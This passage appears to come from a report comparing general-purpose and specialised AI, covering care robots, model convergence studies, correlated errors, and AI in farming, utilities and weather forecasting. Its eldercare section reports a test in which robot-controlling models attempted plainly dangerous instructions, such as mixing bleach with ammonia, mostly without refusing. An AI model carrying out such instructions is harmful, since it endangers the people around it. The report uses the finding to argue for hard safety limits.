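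Results also varied widely by task. Astra excelled at tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. But no model put a single item into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models moved boxes by pressing them between the robot's palms because grasping rarely worked. In an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even though they knew it was fragile.

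Better software around the model might fix some of this. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by another firm, Robocurve, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, at an average AI cost of $164. New controls let the model, with its weights unchanged, send several commands at once, and it then succeeded in all ten attempts for about $13 each.

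### Eldercare as five different jobs

A care home might use AI for jobs that have little in common, such as conversation, reminders, fall detection, lifting and staff training.

| Job | Possible role for a general-purpose model | What somebody must build for the job | A serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Speech and replies | Personal records, a way to alert staff | Misses a sign of illness or distress |
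| Reminders | Wording and follow-up questions | A checked schedule and a clock | Gives the wrong dose or time |
| Fall detection | Describing a camera image after an alarm | Sensors, a fast detector, an alarm line | Misses a fall |
| Lifting | Understanding the request | Force control, body support, an emergency stop | Drops or crushes someone |
| Training carers | Playing a resident in practice conversations | Realistic cases, marking by experienced carers | Teaches a bad habit |

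General-purpose models look strongest in conversation and in training carers, since both mostly use language. Training is also the safest place to start because no resident is present. The models look weakest in lifting, since none of the robot tests above involved lifting a person, and models that break dishes are far from reliable enough to lift someone.

A mobile care robot would need several purpose-built parts whichever model handled conversation. It would need a separate navigation system, since Berman and colleagues found that language models still failed at tasks that required keeping track of their location. A resident's history and preferences are better kept in a separate database, where staff can correct them and a change of model won't erase them. The robot would probably also need a small onboard model. A Princeton researcher quoted in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model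 is shockingly good at robotics* points out that Astra is far too large to run inside a robot, so the robot would lose access to it whenever the internet connection failed.

Safety stops are the part of a care robot that a developer should be least willing to leave to the model. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) describes a Robocurve test in which models controlling real arms received plainly dangerous instructions, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. Astra attempted 97 out of 100 and never refused. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in a fifth of its trials, but only when the instruction was to stab a doll. MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model, attempted everything. Neither kind of model would have protected a confused resident who asked for something harmful, so a care robot needs limits on force, speed and reach that no instruction can override. A model can write the program that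 enforces these limits, as Astra did for its own safety stops in the *VICTR* trial, where the researchers froze the program before the test began.

Fall detection shows how misleading laboratory results can be. In 2012 Fabio Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published detection methods that used worn motion sensors on recordings of 29 real falls. The methods caught 57% of the falls on average, far fewer than in tests where volunteers fell on purpose. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector checks each of 50 residents once a minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It would raise about seven false alarms a day. If each resident fell twice a year, staff would answer roughly 26 false alarms for every real fall, and might well start responding more slowly.

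### What older companion robots achieved

The best evidence on outcomes comes from PARO, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal. It cannot talk, but it responds to touch and sound by moving and making noises. In a 2017 trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes received PARO for short sessions over ten weeks, some received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued usual care.

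In video recordings, residents with PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had only usual care. They also looked at and talked to PARO more than other residents did with the switched-off seal. But scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups. The robotics seem to have added some engagement to what a soft toy already provides, which is a modest benefit for an expensive device.

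ElliQ, a tabletop companion made by Intuition Robotics, starts conversations and suggests activities. New York State's Office for the Aging gave it to hundreds of older people and in 2023 announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. The figure came from users' own reports, with no comparison group. People who disliked the device may have stopped using it, and regular contact with a support programme could have helped by itself. The figure is more impressive than the PARO trial's result but is much weaker evidence.

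ElliQ's maker added generative AI in a version announced in 2024, so this purpose-made companion now gets part of its conversation from general-purpose technology. Results from the earlier version may not apply to the new one. A model that can talk about anything might hold a lonely person's interest for longer, but it can also say things that nobody has checked.

Evidence on newer care robots is even thinner. One care-home robot presented in August 2026 was tested with ten people, all aged 20 to 30. Such a test can reveal whether the software crashes or the speech is too fast for a young adult, but not whether someone with dementia would understand the robot, be frightened by it or trip over it.

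Neither the PARO trial nor the ElliQ figures compared a general-purpose model with a purpose-made one, so eldercare offers almost no evidence about which design works better. Moyle's trial would be a good template for such a comparison. One group of homes could have a companion that runs on a general-purpose model, a second the same device with older scripted replies, and a third no device. The researchers would need to follow residents for months, because much of a new companion's appeal may be its novelty.

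## Measurements of how alike separately built models are

Two organisations that buy AI from different suppliers may still get systems that work in much the same way. Researchers check for this similarity by comparing how models represent the same items internally and what mistakes they make.

### Comparing what happens inside

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates its answer from that list. To compare two models, researchers check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists can differ in length and the same position can mean different things in each model.

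Suppose two models represent five words, and a researcher notes each word's two nearest neighbours in each model.

| Word | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | River, rain | River, pipe | 1 |
| River | Lake, rain | Lake, pipe | 1 |
| Rain | River, lake | Lake, river | 2 |
| Pipe | Pump, rain | Pump, river | 1 |
| Pump | Pipe, rain | Pipe, river | 1 |

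The models have six of ten neighbours in common, an overlap of 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each word has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would have half in common on average. With k neighbours per item and n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which is 2/4 here.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its revision

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied this measure to vision models given pictures from Wikipedia and language models given the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The researchers proposed that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

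"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that there are three reasons to expect separately built models to develop similar representations. First, few representations can serve many tasks at once, so models trained on more tasks have fewer options. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Third, training favours simple solutions over idiosyncratic ones.

The highest overlap was about 0.16 out of 1, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong or weak, and they limited the hypothesis to systems that do many tasks. A model that predicts protein structures might have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and a narrow system may do better with a shortcut that is useless for other tasks.

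In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a flaw in how researchers had measured convergence. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities between items, not just the nearest neighbours. When a network's lists of numbers are long relative to the number of test items, even random lists get a positive CKA score. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Stronger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if the models were not converging.

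To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, τ, as the new zero. A raw score s above τ then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 and a pair of large models scores 0.60. If τ is 0.25 for the small pair and 0.50 for the large pair, both corrected scores are 0.20, and the apparent convergence disappears.

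The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between items or their overall arrangement. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

The reason for this pattern is unsettled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that models learn the same attributes of things but give them different weights. Items that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good model, but the distances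 between them would vary. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more on common English words than on rare ones. If that extends to whole subjects, general-purpose models may be least alike on topics such as minor crops, where each had little training data.

### How detailed the agreement is

Agreement on neighbours can be a crude measure. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and it held steady only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.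 Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because matching ten neighbours among millions is a much stricter test than matching ten among a thousand. That is true, but pairs of models that both used text or both used pictures still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 on the same strict test. Models trained on the same kind of data therefore seem to be alike in detail, while those trained on different kinds seem alike only in broad structure. So the models behind two utilities' help lines may be similar internally even if they come from different suppliers.

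### Specialised scientific models

The evidence described so far comes from general models of text and pictures, but *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for chemistry, materials science or biology. Some take in a molecule as a line of text, while others take in the position of every atom. This study bears most directly on specialised systems because separate groups built many of its models for narrow domains, with their own data and architectures, as would happen if designs diverged.

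The models were more alike than their designs suggest. Those that read molecules as text represented them somewhat as the atom-based models did. Among the materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model, Meta's UMA Medium. Even the representations of general language models given molecules as text were strongly aligned with those of specialised chemistry models that read the same text.

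Shared training data may explain part of this convergence. UMA and many of the other models had been trained on OMat24, the dataset that the test materials came from. On these familiar materials, Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different training data. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from one another.

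On large molecules unlike anything in their training data, the materials models' nearest neighbours were less similar, but by broader measures nearly all the models had much the same representation, which lacked important information. The models grouped by architecture instead of by training data on these molecules. A chemist who checked one model's prediction for an unusual molecule against another's might therefore take a match as confirmation when both models lacked the same information.

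MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other strong models. Orb V3 did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules. MACE-OFF may have learned the kind of shortcut that Huh and colleagues expected of narrow systems. It might still suit a company that works only with small molecules.

In astronomy, specialised training added little in one comparison. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten families of models on galaxy images, only one of which, AstroPT, had trained mainly on galaxies. AstroPT fell within the trend of the general models, both in how well its representations predicted a galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation, and in how similar it was to other models. If a general model already represents galaxies usefully, astronomers can add a small layer to it instead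 of training their own model, which favours a shared base.

The main trend excludes one family, DINOv3, which did not follow the pattern. Its smaller models are distilled from a single large teacher, and the larger of these students were more like the teacher but less like other developers' models. Likeness may therefore depend on what a model learned from as well as on how capable it is.

### Comparing mistakes

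Models can be alike inside and still give different answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that 14 language models had similar representations while processing a problem (a CKA of 0.875) but not in the later layers that produce the answer (0.274). This result calls for caution because they used the uncorrected version of CKA, and untrained networks scored higher than trained ones. Comparing the models' answers directly avoids this problem.

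Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so researchers look at the questions that both get wrong. The small invented example below has four options per question.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 2 | C | B | B | Same wrong answer |
| 3 | B | D | B | Only one wrong |
| 4 | D | A | A | Same wrong answer |
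| 5 | A | C | D | Different wrong answers |

Both models are wrong on three questions and give the same wrong answer on two of them, so they agree on 67% of their shared errors. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree on 33% on average.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

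Models agreed more on errors if they came from the same company, were similar in size, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, the fitted formula gives about 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Changing supplier may therefore do little to avoid shared mistakes if the buyer always wants one of the best models. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates may have changed.

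In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Separate training is very unlikely to produce such a close match, so comparing errors may be a way to detect an undisclosed shared base model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, gave to "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasts have equally variable errors with correlation r, averaging them leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of a single forecast's error variance. At 0.77, averaging removes only about 15% of that variance, compared with 67% for independent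 errors.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates what the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who always said 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything about the questions. The models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community, so some of the correlation may reflect questions that were hard for them. The figure for people comes from other research and may not be comparable.

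### How much agreement to expect

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a similar objection to studies that use exam questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each of two models gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each is 50% accurate overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 50% of questions. But even if the models err independently within each group, the difference in difficulty raises that figure by 32 points, to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

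A reanalysis of both leaderboards used a baseline that accounted for question difficulty. The baseline treated each answer option separately, so it could also account for wrong answers that all models tend to choose. Most of the excesses in agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove the models are independent. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which are presumably similar, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the calculation classifies a question as hard if every model in the group makes the same mistake on it. The excess reappeared when they added other companies' models. In the Hugging Face data, they concluded that some monoculture remains, because the models clustered by developer and family rather than by skill. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

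The right baseline depends on the purpose. The raw rate of shared errors is the right measure for judging whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, since a shared error does the same harm whatever caused it. Testing whether similar design caused the errors requires adjusting for question difficulty, because a model of a completely different design might also get a hard question wrong.

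### Alike in wording, different in method

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs entered in 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

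The programs also became more alike in wording, especially in variable names and the code that loads and plots data. Burtch found no such trend in their overall approach, and their learning algorithms stayed as varied as before. He suggests that people tell an AI assistant which method to use and leave the routine details to it. His measure of approach relies on another AI model's representation of the code, so it may miss some similarities. Contestants also have an unusually strong reason to be original because they are competing.

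If Burtch's explanation is right, utilities that use the same AI agent to build their leak detectors may get similar designs only if they let the agent choose the method.

### From likeness back to design

Two models may be alike because they share parts, such as a base model or a teacher, because they learned from the same data, or because they describe the same world. Only shared parts count as similarity in design. A 99.87% match on errors is strong evidence of shared parts, but the 60% average on Helm could come from any of the three causes.

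Convergence between models' internal representations therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models are absorbing specialised tasks. Materials models could keep their own architectures and suppliers for decades while their representations became more alike. But convergence does weaken one common reason for wanting different designs, which is that they will make different mistakes.

Most of the direct evidence on errors comes from language models. In the *EvoBench* river test, however, the neural networks and physical models described earlier all underestimated floods, which suggests that specialised models may share errors too. A flood agency that wants an independent second forecast would need to compare the models' errors on past floods, because choosing a different kind of model may not be enough.

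## What farms, utilities and companies actually use

Many farms and utilities already use several unrelated kinds of AI. A grower may use one neural network to spray weeds, another to forecast the weather and pick a dry day, and a language model to answer questions about last month's fuel use. Manufacturers and public bodies publish a fair amount about the spraying and weather systems, but less about their language models, which suppliers often sell under their own brand names.

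### Sprayers and crop maps

As John Deere's See & Spray moves through a field, cameras along its boom photograph the ground, processors on the machine identify the weeds, and only the nozzles above them open. Farmers used it on more than five million acres in 2025, according to John Deere (2025), and on just over one million in 2024, according to the company's *See & Spray Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024).

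The average herbicide saving fell over the same period, from 59% to just under 50%. Deere mentions heavy weeds and frequent rain in 2025, and a machine that sprays only weeds saves less herbicide when there are more weeds. The two percentages may also cover slightly different herbicides. The acreage reflects how many farmers bought the system and is a poor guide to how well it works.

A frontier model is unlikely to take over this job soon, because the sprayer moves at up to 15 miles an hour, or 22 feet a second. GPT-6 Astra took more than 18 seconds to make each decision in the cheaper of the robot tests described earlier. With that delay, a sprayer at top speed would drop the herbicide about 400 feet past the weed.

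Deere's announcement doesn't name the network's architecture. Rai, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Site-Specific Disease and Pest Management in Precision Agriculture*, describe convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns, as the conventional choice for this kind of work. They searched for papers from 2019 to 2024 that applied language models, or models that process both images and text, to crop disease, and found only about 40. They concluded that few such models had reached practical farming systems.

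Specialised systems can still take on neighbouring tasks. Deere's second-generation sprayer also applies products other than herbicide and scouts the field, according to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026). TerraClear (2026) spent years mapping rocks on more than 1.5 million acres of fields, and now sells weed maps made with the same imaging and machine-learning software. Its maps arrive the day after the photographs are taken, so its model has hours for work that Deere's must do in a fraction of a second. The maps load directly into other companies' sprayers through the kind of standard connection that lets specialist suppliers compete.

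In India, satellite-based yield estimates help decide how much farmers receive from crop insurance. Under YES-TECH, these estimates count for at least 30% of the official yield figure for rice, wheat and soybeans. Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) reports that nine states had adopted the system by January 2025, and that one of them, Madhya Pradesh, had moved entirely to technology-based estimates. A separate government app identifies pests from photographs. It covers 66 crops and more than 432 pests, and over 10,000 farm advisers use it.

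### Advice by phone

General-purpose models are much more prominent in farm advice. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, all of which combine a language model with other software. If a Kenyan farmer rings to ask in Swahili when to plant beans, a typical service works as follows:

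1. A speech model turns the question into text, and a translation model turns the text into English.
2. A classifier notes that the question concerns beans and needs a weather forecast, which the service fetches from an outside provider.
3. The language model finds the relevant planting advice in a collection of farming documents and writes an answer.
4. The translation model puts the answer into Swahili, and another speech model reads it aloud.

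The farmer hears the answer five to eight seconds after asking. The developers built the classifier separately because language models were only beginning to call outside services when the project started in 2023. Newer models can do this themselves, and Collis and colleagues expect the separate classifier to become obsolete. They think language models may take over speech and translation too. Language models would then have absorbed several of the product's components one at a time, while the documents, the weather data and the phone line would remain.

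In a survey, more than 800 users gave the services an average net promoter score of 60, compared with 46 for digital farming services worldwide. The score is the percentage of users who rate a service 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it 6 or lower. However, the survey didn't measure harvests, and 30% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers generally. A third of respondents said the information was not easy to understand.

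Such a service may not need a frontier model. *KrishokBondhu* (2025), a research system for farmers in Bangladesh, answers calls in Bengali using a store of farming documents and Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. Local speech can be the harder problem. In *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, Babu and Ramadugo (2026) found that recognising regional words accurately was key to building a voice adviser in India.

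Official figures for these services need careful reading. India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot had answered more than 9.3 million questions by December 2025, but they were about government payments, credit and insurance, not how to grow crops. In February 2026, the government launched Bharat-VISTAAR, which gives farming information over an ordinary phone line (ICAR, 2026). NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* describes a common system that each state can adapt. India has roughly 146 million farm holdings, so the 140 million in the title is presumably the number of farmers who could call, not the number who have.

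Product names can also hide what kind of model a product uses. On 1 September 2026, Deere introduced JD, an assistant that answers farmers' questions about their yields, fuel use and machines. JD probably runs on a large language model, but a farmer can't tell from the name whether Deere trained the model itself, fine-tuned an existing one, or pays to use one and adds instructions. Deere accounts for nearly 35% of US farm machinery sales, according to figures in The Iola Register's *John Deere expands reach into AI* (2026). Many farms could therefore depend on Deere for both a sprayer and an assistant, even though the two technologies have almost nothing in common.

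### Floods, leaks and power

Water utilities and flood agencies mostly use specialised models and older software. Google's Flood Hub, the largest AI flood-warning service, publishes river forecasts for more than 100 countries. It uses an LSTM, the type of network that did best in the river tests, trained on data from thousands of rivers. Leak detection systems are more local, such as San Jose Water's acoustic sensors. Treatment plants generally control pumps, air and chemicals with feedback rules decades older than today's AI. Plants may keep these rules because they work, because regulators know them, or because replacing them would interrupt the water supply, so their continued use is weak evidence that a newer design would do worse.

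Electricity is similar. Britain's system operator uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that trained its own neural network on satellite images, weather forecasts and past solar output. To decide which power stations should run, operators still use software that solves the underlying equations. Control rooms are starting to use language models for paperwork. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI, to analyse outage reports.

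Both the flood model and the solar model use weather forecasts as input, so an error in a weather model can affect a farm, a reservoir and a power grid on the same day.

### AI weather models in service

A weather forecast has two stages. First, a weather service estimates the current state of the whole atmosphere by combining its previous short-range forecast with observations from satellites, aircraft and ground stations. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis. Then a model calculates how the weather will develop from there. Traditional models solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. Most AI models instead learn from about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed in a dataset called ERA5.

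The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into service in February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, though the ensemble uses a coarser grid. It also reported that the ensemble's network had only 229 million weights.

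AIFS is specialised by type of data and serves many industries. The current version, in operation since 12 May 2026, uses one network to forecast soil moisture for farmers, runoff for water managers, and wind at 100 metres (roughly turbine height) and sunlight for energy companies (ECMWF, 2026). The boundaries between AI designs therefore needn't match those between industries. For example, a farm can use the same weather model as a wind park, but unrelated systems for its sprayer and chatbot.

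Other weather services have chosen different mixtures of their own work and other people's.

| Weather service | AI model | Origin | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS | Its own | In service |
| Germany | AICON | Its own, with shared European software | In service |
| Norway | Bris | Its own, with shared European software | Entering service |
| United States | AIGFS | Fine-tuned from Google DeepMind's GraphCast | In service |
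| United Kingdom | FastNet | Developed with the Alan Turing Institute | Research |
| United Kingdom | WeatherNext 3 | Google | Experimental assessment |

The European services share much of what goes into their models, though this common base is limited to weather forecasting. In *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, Ehlert (2026) describes how ECMWF and 17 national services work together on datasets, methods and software. They also share trained models, which saves each service some of the cost of training. Their common toolkit, Anemoi, comes with more than 800 prepared datasets, according to ECMWF's *Anemoi*. Anyone can download AIFS and run its single-forecast version on one graphics processor.

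The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) started from a company's model, GraphCast, and fine-tuned it on its own analyses and on European data. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that the resulting model needs about 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's main physics model uses for a 16-day forecast. It predicts the paths of tropical storms better than the physics model five to six days ahead, but is somewhat worse at predicting their strength.

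NOAA also built an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts. Wang and colleagues rated it about equal to the physics ensemble in October 2025, but insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported when the ensemble launched in December that it stayed accurate 18 to 24 hours longer. A hybrid that pools the 31 AI forecasts with 31 from the physics model beat both ensembles on all the main weather fields, though not on hurricane strength. Part of the gain may come from having twice as many forecasts, but it also suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different mistakes, whereas separately built language models often make the same ones.

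Google DeepMind has no hurricane-specific model and uses its everyday weather model to forecast storms, a DeepMind scientist explains in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The article cites a DeepMind paper that found the model's three-day forecasts to be as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2026, the US National Hurricane Center added the model to some of the blends of models that guide its forecasts of storms' paths and strength. Forecasters still choose which models to trust, because a single model's predicted track can change greatly from one run to the next.

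US forecasting increasingly depends on Google, which supplied the base model for AIGFS and the model that hurricane forecasters consult. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* reports that the National Weather Service also chose Google Cloud as the main provider for its supercomputing and expects the full system to be ready by the start of 2027.

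None of these services plans to give up physics-based models. An official told FedScoop that the National Weather Service will probably never stop using them, and the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* calls them the foundation of Britain's forecasts and severe weather warnings. Caution and habit may be part of the reason, but most AI models also depend on a physics-based system for the analysis, the starting point for their forecasts.

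In 2025 a team led by the University of Chicago compared AI models on past Indian monsoons, picked AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, and combined them with Indian rainfall records to forecast the monsoon, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The Indian government then texted the forecasts to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. In follow-up surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting plans. AIFS, which was built in Europe partly for other purposes, may therefore have influenced more farming decisions than any chatbot designed for farmers.

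### What happened when the shared input changed

Even independently built weather models tend to use the same data. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan write in *ECMWF Newsletter #183* that the vast majority of AI forecasting systems train on ERA5 and start their forecasts from ECMWF's analysis. In 2026 ECMWF improved its physics system, which changed that analysis, and tested how the change affected five AI models over two months of weather.

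The physics forecasts got better, but none of the AI forecasts did. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet were about as accurate as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the first version of AIFS got worse. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) points out that only the three that got worse had a fine-tuning stage. Fine-tuning on recent analyses had made them more accurate, but also more sensitive to the details of those analyses. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that AIFS's errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

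ECMWF solved the problem for its own model by fine-tuning the new version on samples of the new analysis, though Arctic temperature forecasts remained slightly worse. It stopped running the four outside models, partly because of this problem but also because two couldn't forecast rain and the developers of the other two had moved on to newer models. A small weather service that had fine-tuned a model on ECMWF's analysis would have had to retrain it or accept worse forecasts.

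ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a version of AIFS that learns only from observations, so it doesn't need the analysis. It reads the last 30 hours of measurements in six-hour steps and then makes a forecast. The prototype now runs on live data, which has gaps and delays that carefully prepared historical datasets leave out. If it becomes accurate enough, AI weather models could stop relying on physics-based systems, though they would still need the same satellites.

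### Which language models companies pay for

No official body counts companies' AI models by supplier. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but it asked what the technology did, not who supplied the model. The available figures on suppliers come mostly from investors and from businesses that sell access to models.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 US decision-makers in late 2025. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, leaving 12% for all others. In 2023, by its estimates, OpenAI had half the market and Anthropic an eighth. A company may therefore change its main supplier within a couple of years, though the market still depends on three suppliers.

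Many companies use several models at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said they used five or more, up from 29% a year earlier. Using more models may add little variety, because five models could come from two suppliers, and even models from different suppliers share many errors.

Estimates of how much open-weight models are used depend on who is counted. Menlo put their share of companies' use at 11% in 2025, down from 19% the year before. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, open-weight models handled about a third of the text by late 2025. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and watch prices, while a bank is more likely to sign a contract with one of the large suppliers.

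In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, tracing fine-tuned versions back to the models they came from. The map shows how readily people adapt open models, but not how many of the adapted models anyone uses, because uploading a model takes minutes and abandoned ones stay on the site.

### Gartner's forecast

The research firm Gartner predicted that by 2027 more than half of the AI models companies use would be specific to a domain or company, up from 1% in 2023. People who sell specialised AI often repeat the forecast. TechRadar's *Domain-specific AI models are the future of enterprise ROI* cites it, for example, and its author leads AI work at Altimetrik, a technology services company.

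The 1% makes sense only for generative AI. A count that included companies' older predictive models would have started far higher.

Even for generative AI, the answer depends on what "specific" means. In Menlo's 2024 survey, only 9% of the models in use were fine-tuned, well short of half. But about half of companies used retrieval to give a model their own documents. If that makes a model company-specific, the forecast may already have come true without companies having to train specialised models.

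Counting models can also give a different result from counting use. Suppose a company sends 9,900 of its 10,000 daily queries to one general-purpose model and the other 100 to two fine-tuned ones. Two-thirds of its models are specialised, but they handle 1% of the queries. Gartner's forecast could be correct for such a company even though a general-purpose model had absorbed nearly all its tasks.

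In Khaleej Times' *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (2026), an executive at the software company Zoho says that businesses increasingly run smaller, specialised models on ordinary processors and keep large models for difficult work. That would be sensible, because a small model can sort invoices cheaply, but the executive gives no figures for how many businesses do it.

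### Firms that switched

A few companies have described changing the models they rely on. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, began with a customised system based on OpenAI's models. In 2025 it reported that seven newer models had outperformed its original system on its own legal benchmark, and it started to offer models from Anthropic and Google as well. Harvey kept its customers, legal documents and software while changing the underlying models. This resembles Bloomberg's experience with BloombergGPT, except that Harvey had not trained a model from scratch, so it did not have to abandon one when it switched.

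Others have moved towards their own models. The coding tool Cursor relied on other companies' models until October 2025, when it added its own, Composer, designed to be fast at the edits its users make most often. *Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article by the law firm CMS, describes a version of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.6 that was fine-tuned for legal work and matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. Kimi 2.6 has a trillion weights, so specialised models aren't always small.

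Both legal products are built on a general-purpose model that someone else trained, even though the two examples seem to point in opposite directions. They differ in how much each company changes the model's weights, and that can change with every new release. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a company that fine-tunes a model successfully has a reason to announce it, while one that works on a model for six months and then goes back to renting usually doesn't.

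## If general models take over: shared failures and shared safeguards

Organisations that build on the same general-purpose model may make the same mistake at the same time. This can do more harm than the same number of separate mistakes.

### Ten water utilities

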